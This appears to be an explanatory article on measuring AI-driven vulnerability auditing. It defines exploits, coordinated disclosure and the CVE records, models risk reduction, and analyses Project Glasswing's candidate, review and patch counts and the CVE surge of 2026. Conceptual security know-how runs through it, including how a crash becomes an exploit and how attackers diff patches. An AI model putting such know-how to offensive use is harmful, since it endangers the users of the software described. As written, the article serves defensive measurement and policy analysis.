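# Counting vulnerabilities found versus measuring risk reduced by AI auditing

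## What a vulnerability is and what reducing risk means

A software security audit searches a program for flaws that an attacker could use. Skilled people used to do most of this work, with tools that fed a program odd input and watched for crashes. Language models now do a good deal of it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes one such model, which takes a program and a short instruction, reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report. The companies that build these models publish totals of the flaws found, which run to thousands.

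If an AI auditor reports a thousand vulnerabilities, we can't tell from the total alone how much safer anyone is. We also need to know what kind of thing the auditor counted and what would have happened to the same software without the audit.

### From bug to attack

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend, and most bugs have nothing to do with security. A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that only a mailbox's owner can read it. Some organizations define the term more broadly. CERT/CC, a US center that helps people report and handle flaws, defines it in its entry *Vulnerability* as any conditions that let someone violate a stated or implied security policy, so a careless configuration can qualify as well as a coding mistake.

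Suppose a program displays pictures with captions. Its author set aside memory for a caption of 100 characters but forgot to check the length, so a caption of 120 characters spills into neighboring memory and crashes the program. For someone who writes all the captions herself, on her own laptop, this is just a bug. If a clinic puts the same program behind its website so that patients can upload photographs, strangers can send captions too. The clinic relies on a guarantee that visitors can upload pictures and do nothing else, but a stranger with a long caption can at least knock the site offline. The same bug is now a vulnerability because strangers can use it to break that guarantee.

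An exploit is input or code that makes use of a vulnerability. To turn the crash into an exploit that takes over the clinic's server, the attacker must find out where the extra characters land in memory and choose them so that the server runs the attacker's own commands. The exploit must also work on the clinic's version of the software with the clinic's defenses switched on. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) emphasizes that an input that crashes a program may give the attacker no useful foothold, and that an exploit that works reliably on a test machine may still fail against a well-defended target. Against a phone or a browser, the attacker may have to join several vulnerabilities into an exploit chain. Defenders write exploits too. A researcher who takes over her own test server with a crafted picture has made a proof of concept, which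 is good evidence that the flaw matters and harms nobody.

If someone uploads the crafted picture to the real clinic without permission, that is an attack, and the vulnerability has been "exploited in the wild". The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a similar definition. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even those against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine that defenders set up to draw attackers. Research, proofs of concept and scanning for weak systems do not count.

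### From suspicion to installed patch

When an AI auditor reads the picture program and notes the missing length check, it produces a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that nobody else has checked. The finding may be wrong, for example because another part of the program trims every caption first. If someone other than the finder reproduces the crash and judges it a security flaw, the candidate becomes a confirmed vulnerability. The true-positive rate is the share of checked findings that turn out to be valid, and it depends on who checks them and which findings they choose to check. A rate measured only on the most promising reports is weak evidence about the rest.

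The auditor then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person who looks after the software, who is often an unpaid volunteer. A finding becomes an accepted vulnerability when the maintainer agrees that it is a security flaw. Maintainers can reasonably refuse. For example, the picture program's maintainer might answer that the manual warns against opening strangers' files. Some auditors do part of the maintainer's work in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its policy in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the report includes a suggested patch if Anthropic has one.

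After acceptance, someone writes the repair, tests it and merges it into the project's code, which fixes the flaw upstream. Valid findings that are known but not yet fixed make up the backlog. Users are no safer until the maintainer releases a version with the repair and they install it. If other products contain the picture program as a component, each of their makers has to take in the repair and ship a new version too. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, calls the delay before they do so the "upstream patch gap". *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) defines the plain patch gap as the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. Online services are an exception because, as CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out, a company that runs its own website can repair a flaw in place, with nothing for users to install.

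The labels on a published total cover only part of this path. On the dashboard where Anthropic tracks its findings, "acknowledged" means that the maintainer has responded to the report, not necessarily agreed with it, and "patched upstream" means that a patch has landed since the report. Neither label indicates whether users have installed the patch. Outside researchers who work from public records lack the same information. Mosk warns that those records show when vendors issued fixes, but not whether or when users installed them.

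### Disclosure and its deadlines

Between the report and the release, the finder and the maintainer know about a flaw and users do not. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to manage this period. The finder tells the maintainer first, they share information with others who need it, such as companies whose products contain the flawed code, and the public learns of the flaw later, preferably along with a fix. People used to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC avoids the phrase because people disagree about what is responsible. Vendors object to finders publishing a flaw before a patch exists, while finders think vendors take irresponsibly long to produce one.

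Finders set deadlines to deal with slow fixes. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave vendors 90 days, which became a common standard. If a fix reached users in time, the team published the technical details 30 days later. Otherwise it published at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a vendor about to ship a fix. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and had seen many fixes take over six months and some never arrive. Slow fixes do harm mainly because others often find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery.

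AI has heightened that worry, and the 90-day window is shrinking. Silvanovich, writing for Project Zero in November 2026, argued that language models make it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same bug. Project Zero now publishes bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The window will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, effective for reports it makes from January 1, 2027 (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*).

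The two organizations disagree about whether to withhold technical details once a patch is out. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days before publishing them in full, to give users time to install the fix. Silvanovich thinks such a wait no longer offers much protection, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy.

### The public records

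A flaw that becomes public usually receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The program authorizes software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and other organizations to issue identifiers, and the maker of the affected product normally gets the first chance to issue one. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. An issuer should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and must publish the record within 72 hours of making the flaw public. Products that share the same flawed code share one identifier, so the caption flaw would get a single CVE even if forty products contained it. An issuer who cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean toward assigning an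 identifier, and can reject the record later.

The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, lists every CVE. Its analysts add the type of weakness, the products affected and a severity score, which grades how bad the flaw could be, not how likely an attack is. They used to aim to do this for every record, but in April 2026 NIST (2026) limited the work to CVEs that meet its priority criteria because submissions were growing faster than its staff could handle. The rest stay in the database as "lowest priority", without the added analysis unless a user asks for it or staff find time.

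Two catalogues list vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a vendor update. It does not consider how easy a flaw would be to exploit. CISA (2026) directs US federal agencies to decide what to patch first based on whether a flaw is on the list, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue, and Mosk combines the two to date the first known exploitation of each flaw.

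Both catalogues record when exploitation became publicly known, which may be some time after it began, and a flaw missing from both may still have been exploited without the victims noticing. A vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure is called a zero-day. One that they first use after disclosure is an n-day, and installing the patch promptly would often have stopped the attack.

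### Risk reduced

None of these records shows how much an audit reduced risk. Risk reduced is the expected harm from attacks without the audit minus the expected harm with it. Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability. Because the audit took place, the expected harm without it can only be estimated. As Mosk points out, finding a vulnerability is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it.

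For a single flaw, let *p* be the chance in any month that attackers find it and begin to use it, *H* the harm they would then do, and *T* the number of months by which the audit brings forward the day when users have the fix. As long as *p* × *T* is small,

risk reduced ≈ *p* × *T* × *H*.

*T* runs to the date when users would have had the fix anyway. If another researcher would have reported the caption flaw a week later, *T* is one week, however serious the flaw. If nobody installs the fix, *T* is zero and so is the risk reduced. *H* includes only the harm that attackers would not have caused by another route. Attackers who lose one way in may take another, and Pesoli and colleagues list stolen passwords, social engineering and older known flaws among the cheaper routes.

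An audit that finds more flaws can reduce risk by much less. In an invented example, one audit finds a single flaw in the login page of a popular remote-access product. Attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding and using it, they would do $10 million of harm, and the audit gets the fix to users ten months sooner. The risk reduced is about 0.02 × 10 × $10 million, or $2 million. A second audit finds a hundred flaws in a program for cataloguing stamps, which few people run and no attacker has a reason to study. Each flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of being found and used, the harm would be $100,000, and the fix again arrives ten months sooner. Each fix reduces risk by about $100, and all hundred together reduce it by about $10,000, one two-hundredth as much as the first audit's single fix.

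Better AI tools have two opposing effects in the formula. If attackers have models like the auditor's, *p* rises and each early fix reduces risk more. If other defenders have them too, someone else would soon have found the same flaw, so *T* shrinks and less of the benefit is due to any one audit.

Publishing a flaw can also add risk. CISA notes that a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely, though it does not guarantee them. Releasing a fix can add risk too. Project Zero treats a public patch to source code as usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers compare the old and new code to see what changed. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is then running software with a publicly known flaw.

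For years Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers. A typical report described one link of an exploit chain. Building the rest took a lot of work, and anyone able to do it could usually find flaws of their own. This argument assumed that the flaws were few and the remaining work was difficult. Silvanovich's account casts doubt on both assumptions. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and she considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit.

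Between the release of a fix and its installation, attackers can study the patch and exploit the flaw. If someone else would have found and published the flaw later anyway, users face this danger with or without the audit, so it roughly cancels out. An audit can increase risk when the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each month of finding and exploiting such a flaw, an attack would cause $10 million in harm, and the product will be retired in 20 months. Without an audit, the expected harm is about $200,000. Suppose instead that an audit finds the flaw and the vendor releases a fix the same day, but users take two months to install it. During that time, attackers who have studied the patch have a 2% chance each month of exploiting the flaw. The expected harm is then about $400,000, so the audit has doubled the risk. If users had installed the fix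 within a week, the expected harm would have been about $50,000, and the audit would have cut the risk by about three quarters.

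## One audit program counted at every stage from candidate to fix

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic publishes counts for most stages from suspected flaw to patch, which makes the program a good test of how much a total depends on its definition. In autumn 2026, a reader could have seen Glasswing credited with 129,000, 37,966, 6,009, 629 or 217 flaws, all of them real counts of different things.

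### Who got the model and what they scanned

Anthropic started the program on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partner organizations. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them, but withheld the model from the general public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access in June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Since October, vetted security teams have also been able to apply for Mythos models under the three access tiers described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

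The partners mostly scan their own code. Anthropic separately scans open-source software and had covered more than 1,000 projects by late May. Only the open-source work has a public record. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that whatever Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches never appears in that record.

For the partners, outsiders have only totals and a few examples. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after one month. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. Anthropic's own scans had produced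 fewer than 38,000 candidates a month later, so most of the 129,000 must have come from partners.

Mozilla's 271 is a count of fixes, because the same organization found the flaws and repaired them. The 129,000 is a count of verified findings, with no public breakdown of who verified them, how serious they were or how many the partners have fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained early on, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it.

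### The open-source counts of November 2, 2026

Anthropic keeps the open-source record in a dashboard, which gives totals for each stage, and a ledger, which lists each finding as a hash, a digital fingerprint of its details. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed since the finding was listed.

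The dashboard counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces as a candidate. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge whether the bug is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainer. The table shows the totals Anthropic (2026) posted on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the same figures for reports and patches on November 30.

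| Stage | Findings | Share of an earlier stage | Share of all candidates | A headline the number would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | 100% | Claude flags 37,966 possible flaws |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | 16.8% | Outside firms have checked one suspected flaw in six |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed | 15.8% | Outside firms judge 6,009 bugs real |
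| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | 13.4% | Anthropic reports 5,087 findings to 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of reported | 9.6% | Maintainers reply to 3,635 reports |
| Patched upstream | 629 | 12.4% of reported | 1.7% | Projects release fixes for 629 reported flaws |

Not every report went through every stage. The outside firms checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in its summary, but nearly two thirds were still candidate findings when they reached the maintainer.

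Most confirmed findings have not been reported. The firms judged 6,009 findings valid, and Anthropic has reported 1,862 of them, or 31%. Some of the other 4,147 will never need a report, because the project already knew about the bug or would decline to fix it. Others are real bugs that Anthropic has not yet had the capacity to report, so finding them has not yet protected anyone. The dashboard does not separate the two groups.

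The dashboard doesn't show how many vulnerabilities maintainers accepted, since an acknowledgement means only that they replied. A patch is better evidence that a maintainer agrees, though maintainers may also fix an ordinary bug without considering it a security issue. Anthropic also doesn't count patch installations.

The dashboard also lists 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. One finding can have both, so the total may count some vulnerabilities twice. Either can also exist before a patch does.

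### What the 94.2% includes

The 94.2% true-positive rate covers only the 6,376 reviewed findings. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might not fix a bug because the flawed code is hard to reach, or because the project never promised to guard against that kind of misuse. Some of these bugs break no security guarantee, so they are not vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts them because the firms finish their work before the maintainer sees the report and can give a verdict. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable one, though slower to appear.

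Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported in May that 90.6% of these were valid, but only 62.4% were both valid and confirmed as high or critical. It applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and projected that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as such.

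That projection assumes that the 31,590 candidates without outside review resemble the ones already checked. They may not, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed group is not a random sample. If 94.2% of the unreviewed candidates were valid, the program would have found about 35,800 real bugs. If half were, the total would be about 21,800. We can't determine which is closer from the reviewed findings alone, but the same firms could settle the question cheaply by reviewing a random sample of a few hundred of the remaining candidates.

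There are already signs that the unreviewed findings are worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that on October 8 Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk. On November 2 the dashboard listed 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic said the total fell because many findings duplicated its others and it had withdrawn some. So perhaps a third of the bulk reports described a bug that Anthropic had already logged. An outside firm would probably have caught many of these duplicates before they reached the maintainers.

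Anthropic has since made unreviewed reporting a regular service. Its scanner, described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), sends reports to projects that sign up, and no person checks them first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, have rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far.

The 94.2% has another problem, which is visible only in comparison with earlier versions of the dashboard. The May column below comes from the first version, which Anthropic (2026) posted on May 22, except for the ledger's 27 fixes, which come from *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). For late August, the review figures come from EconoTimes, and the candidates, patches and ledger entries come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity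 is a researcher at VulnCheck, a security firm that catalogues exploited vulnerabilities.

| | May 22 | Late August | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reviewed but not judged valid | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| True-positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched upstream (dashboard) | 97 | 421 | 629 |
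| Marked "fixed" (ledger) | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Between late August and November the firms reviewed 1,368 more findings, but the number judged valid rose by 1,433 and the number that failed fell from 432 to 367. Some findings counted as failures in August must therefore have later passed or dropped out of the count. There may be a good reason for this, such as firms correcting earlier mistakes, but Anthropic's notes on the November update explain only why three reporting totals fell. If the August failures had stood, the November rate could not have been above about 93%. The gap between that and the reported rate is small, but it accounts for at least a third of the improvement since August.

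### VulnCheck's critique

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on November 9, is Garrity's harshest account of the program. It compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and reports that Anthropic gained nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Garrity's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic had reached 442, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and he knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

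Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic sells the model. Cornelißen, who compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard, runs a small AI scanning service.

Cornelißen found the individual numbers correct but doubted how they had been interpreted. The 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic. The 629 on the dashboard includes every reported vulnerability for which the maintainers have since released a fix. Garrity's 217 includes only the ledger entries with the status "fixed", which Cornelißen treats as part of the 629.

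The two counts have differed since May, probably in part because of the delay before publication. Under its policy for these reports, Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, so a flaw could be fixed weeks before its ledger entry was opened. But the delay can't explain the whole gap. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by early September, and all of those were past the 45-day mark by November 2, when the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Most likely Anthropic is also slow to update the ledger's labels. Garrity had complained in September that the ledger received only rare bulk updates and that its lists of identifiers did not agree with each other.

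So 217 is too low a count of fixes, and 629 is the better figure, although outsiders can't check all of it. The "15 fixes since September" is also too low, since the dashboard shows an increase of 208.

The denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but Anthropic had not told maintainers about most of those candidates, so they had no chance to fix them. The right fraction for measuring how maintainers respond is 629 out of 5,087 (12.4%), while 629 out of 37,966 (1.7%) is a fair measure of how much of what Claude suspects ends in a repair. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, mistakenly gives 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of the 5,276 ledger entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

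A duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so Garrity is mistaken to take the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. His table has duplicates rising from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, slightly more than the 1,654 in his text. The two entries in the earlier ledger were labeled "merged", so, as EconoTimes points out, the two categories are not directly comparable. Duplicates do make up 22% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the 37,966 candidates have a similar share of repeats, Anthropic's top-line total is too high by thousands.

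A count he made in September is better evidence for his worry. He counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that someone else found them first. Others may also have found some of the 419 withdrawn entries first, since Anthropic withdraws a finding that repeats a known issue. It also withdraws findings it has retracted or whose details it has edited under a new hash, so the 419 are not all mistakes.

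Filtering the ledger for "disclosed" findings probably includes fixed ones, because Anthropic disclosed those too. That would explain why the filter returns more findings than Garrity thinks it should, which makes him suspect a fault in the ledger as well. The ledger has 4,866 findings that Anthropic has reported and maintainers have not yet fixed. Adding the 217 fixed ones gives 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports.

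The 442 CVEs are a useful independent check on Anthropic's own list, which had 230. Their share of all CVEs is a poor measure of the program, since most reported findings are still unfixed and unpublished. The two exploited CVEs are harder to interpret. One is a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets anyone read a site's database without logging in, so at least one of the findings was plainly useful to attackers. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that the rest were not, but exploitation would also be low if Anthropic's reports had led to fixes before attackers found the flaws, which would be a success.

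The rest of the critique is still serious. Candidates pile up faster than anyone can deal with them, and the number that had not reached a maintainer rose from 21,423 in May to 32,879 in November. Anthropic can't keep up with the checking, so maintainers have been taking some of it on. Anthropic (2026) conceded much of this on October 8, when it announced its Cyber Mission, a program to help defenders. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

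### Following each month's reports

Even 12.4% is not a good measure of how well maintainers are keeping up, because recent reports have had almost no time to be patched. In May, Anthropic said its patch numbers were low partly because most reports were still early in their 90-day window. It also thought it was missing some fixes that maintainers had made without an advisory, and it accepted that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

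Combining old and new reports can make progress look like failure. Suppose a program sends 1,000 reports on July 1 and 4,000 on October 1.

| Reports sent | Number | Fixed after one month | Fixed after three months | Fixed after four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 500 (50%) | 550 (55%) |
| October 1 | 4,000 | 600 (15%) | not yet known | not yet known |

On October 1, just before the new reports go out, maintainers have fixed 50% of all reports. On November 1 they have fixed 1,150 of 5,000, or 23%. The overall share has fallen even though maintainers are fixing new reports 50% faster than they did in July. So far 15% of the October batch is fixed, compared with 10% of the July batch at the same age.

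Glasswing's totals have moved in much the same way. Maintainers had patched 6% of reports by May 22, about 18% by late August (based on the 2,298 findings the ledger then listed as disclosed or fixed), and 12% by November. The number of reports more than doubled in the ten weeks between the last two counts, so the fall from 18% to 12% doesn't show whether maintainers slowed down or kept pace.

The published totals put a rough upper limit on the share of the oldest reports that maintainers had fixed. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22. If all 629 patches in the November total were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. If a third of the 1,129 unchecked reports in that group were duplicates that Anthropic has since dropped, the limit rises to about 52%. The true share is probably well below either figure, because some of the 629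 patches must be for later reports. By November, the early window no longer explained the low fix rate for reports sent in May.

Average repair times have the opposite bias. In May, Anthropic put the average time to a patch at two weeks for the high- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported. The average can include only patched bugs, so it leaves out the 455 still waiting, some of which will take months.

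Anthropic could fix both problems with one table. It would show the share of each month's reports patched within 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, separating reports that outside firms had checked from those sent directly. Anthropic should keep each report in the month it was sent, and say how many it later withdrew or marked as duplicates. Outsiders can't build this table properly from the ledger. While a finding's details are sealed, they can see when Claude discovered it but not when a maintainer released a patch. The findings with published details are a skewed sample, because a patch is one of the events that lead to publication.

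Cornelißen offers his own service as a contrast. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, checking each one before a maintainer sees it, and 80% now have fixes. Careful checking may explain why that rate is much higher than 12.4%, but he has few reports and does not give their ages, so it isn't clear how much of the difference it accounts for.

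## What the number of published vulnerabilities measures

Few programs publish counts as detailed as Glasswing's. For most software, outsiders can count only the CVEs, and they often treat the total as a grade, so that the product with more CVEs looks less safe. This is weak evidence, because the total mixes three quantities. Over any period, roughly,

CVEs published = flaws present × share of them found and published × identifiers per published flaw.

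A product's published vulnerability count depends on how many flaws its code contains, what share of them people find, and how many identifiers are issued for them. Only the number of flaws is a property of the software. The share found depends mostly on how hard people look, and the number of identifiers depends on the issuer's rules, so the count can double while the code stays the same.

### Four biases

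Steve Christey and Brian Martin each helped run a large vulnerability database and were tired of seeing others misuse the data to rank competing products. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four biases that shape vulnerability statistics.

Selection bias comes from the choice of what to examine and how. In August 2008 a single researcher, using a crude but effective method, reported so many flaws in how programs handle symlinks (files that point to other files) that the spike stands out in ten years of records. The increase came from his search rather than from programmers suddenly becoming careless about symlinks.

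Publication bias concerns which findings become public. One prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems decided to keep his findings private to give his new business an advantage. Christey and Martin expected journalists to write about the 2013 vulnerability figures for these systems without mentioning him.

Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for differences in how people split or merge flaws. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives each its own. If the picture program is missing the same length check in its code for captions, titles and photo credits, that could correctly be counted as one vulnerability or three.

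Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring. A researcher may report a flaw that isn't one, or exaggerate how bad it is. Database staff often give a vague report the highest possible score because they can't rule out the worst case, so a report with less detail can look more serious. Comparisons of raw totals also ignore severity, and a product with twice as many flaws may have mostly minor ones.

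Martin applied the same reasoning to the 2025 total in jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). The CVE program published 48,175 records that year, but VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE and many flaws without one, tracked only 44,146 vulnerabilities. Some of the difference comes from duplicates. Martin describes researchers who "farm" CVEs by requesting a new one for each lightly altered copy of the same hobby web program, although a flaw in shared code is supposed to get only one identifier. Some of the difference is harmless, since a CVE published in 2025 can describe a flaw disclosed years earlier. VulnDB's staff also judged that 311 of the year's disclosures were not vulnerabilities.

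### A new rule for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers and, through Android, most phones. Until 2024 its developers tended to avoid CVEs because they thought other people assigned them badly. In February 2024 the kernel project began issuing its own CVEs, and the number of CVEs published for it rose sharply.

Linux kernel developers often can't tell which of the bugs they fix an attacker could use. Their policy, described in the kernel documentation's *CVEs*, is to be "overly cautious" and assign a CVE identifier to any bug fix they identify as a potential security issue. The engineering firm sigma star (2024) connects this policy to a CVE program rule that a patch for a bug with potential negative impact gets an identifier, even if no one has shown that the bug is exploitable.

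Under the policy, only a small share of kernel changes get CVE numbers. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (2024), by Lee Jones, one of the three people who assign them, describes the process. At first, all three reviewed every change to the stable versions of the kernel. A change with three votes got a CVE, and one with two votes got a second look. Over the first few months, they assigned 863 CVEs across 16,514 changes, or about 5%, and later rejected 65 after others objected. A fix for a crash or a data leak would qualify, but a fix for a broken indicator light never would.

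The Linux kernel's CVE team does not try to limit CVEs to severe flaws. The same kernel runs in phones, servers and factory equipment, and a flaw that nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another. According to the kernel documentation, many kernel CVEs will not matter for a given user's systems.

By 2025 the kernel team was the third-largest source of CVEs in the world, according to Martin. The global total rose from about 28,300 in 2023 to 39,700 in 2024 in the data behind *Cyber vulnerabilities* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI warns that the kernel's thousands of new CVEs inflate the figures for 2024 and 2025.

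The Linux kernel's CVE count for 2023 was misleadingly low, so comparing it with the count for 2025 makes the kernel seem to have become much more dangerous. Jones admits that many people who maintained their own versions of Linux, himself included to a point, used to install only the fixes that had CVEs, and so missed hundreds of security-related repairs.

The new rule can also make the count misleadingly low. The team automatically assigns a CVE only after a fix exists, so the count would fall if the developers fixed fewer bugs. The team also assigns no CVEs for flaws found only in kernel versions it no longer supports, however many there are.

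### The surge of 2026

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, in *100.000 CVEs*). The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The growth rate also differs between counts. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, about double (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Epoch AI's data show 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months, nearly triple.

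Changes in cataloguing explain much of the growth in early 2026. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), by Jerry Gamblin, who forecasts CVE volumes for FIRST, an association of security response teams, compares January to April with the same months of 2025. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs, up from 785, partly because its staff were assigning identifiers to old advisories that had none. VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other issuer has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they added 4,339 CVEs. The net increase across all issuers was 4,323, according to Epoch AI's data, so gains and losses among the other issuers nearly canceled out. Patchstack, which reports flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, published 43% fewer CVEs than a year earlier, but this doesn't mean the add-ons had become 43% safer.

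Cataloguing does not explain all of GitHub's growth. Vulnerability reports across the site quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarizes FIRST's revised forecast of about 66,000 CVEs for the year, lists both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting as causes of the rise.

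The revised forecast soon proved far too low. Gamblin had assumed that issuers would go on publishing much as they had in the spring.

| Month | CVEs in 2025 | Gamblin's May forecast for 2026 | CVEs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,977 | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| July | 3,725 | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| September | 4,312 | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| October | 4,235 | 5,784 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 5,593 | 17,223 |

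The yearly columns come from Epoch AI. From May to November, issuers published about 59,400 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to issue about 10,800 from May to December. Even if all of those were old flaws getting a number for the first time, they would explain less than a fifth of the rise. Minor flaws don't explain it either, because CVEs scored high or critical grew about as fast as the total, from 2,035 in January to 7,995 in November, although issuers usually assign these scores themselves.

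Microsoft is the clearest case of growth from more searching. In October it fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in its monthly release (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*), more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). By November it had fixed more than 5,100 in the year, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year before (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Windows can't have acquired ten times as many flaws in twelve months. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase, and Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that the flaws its AI tools found went through the same validation as any other report.

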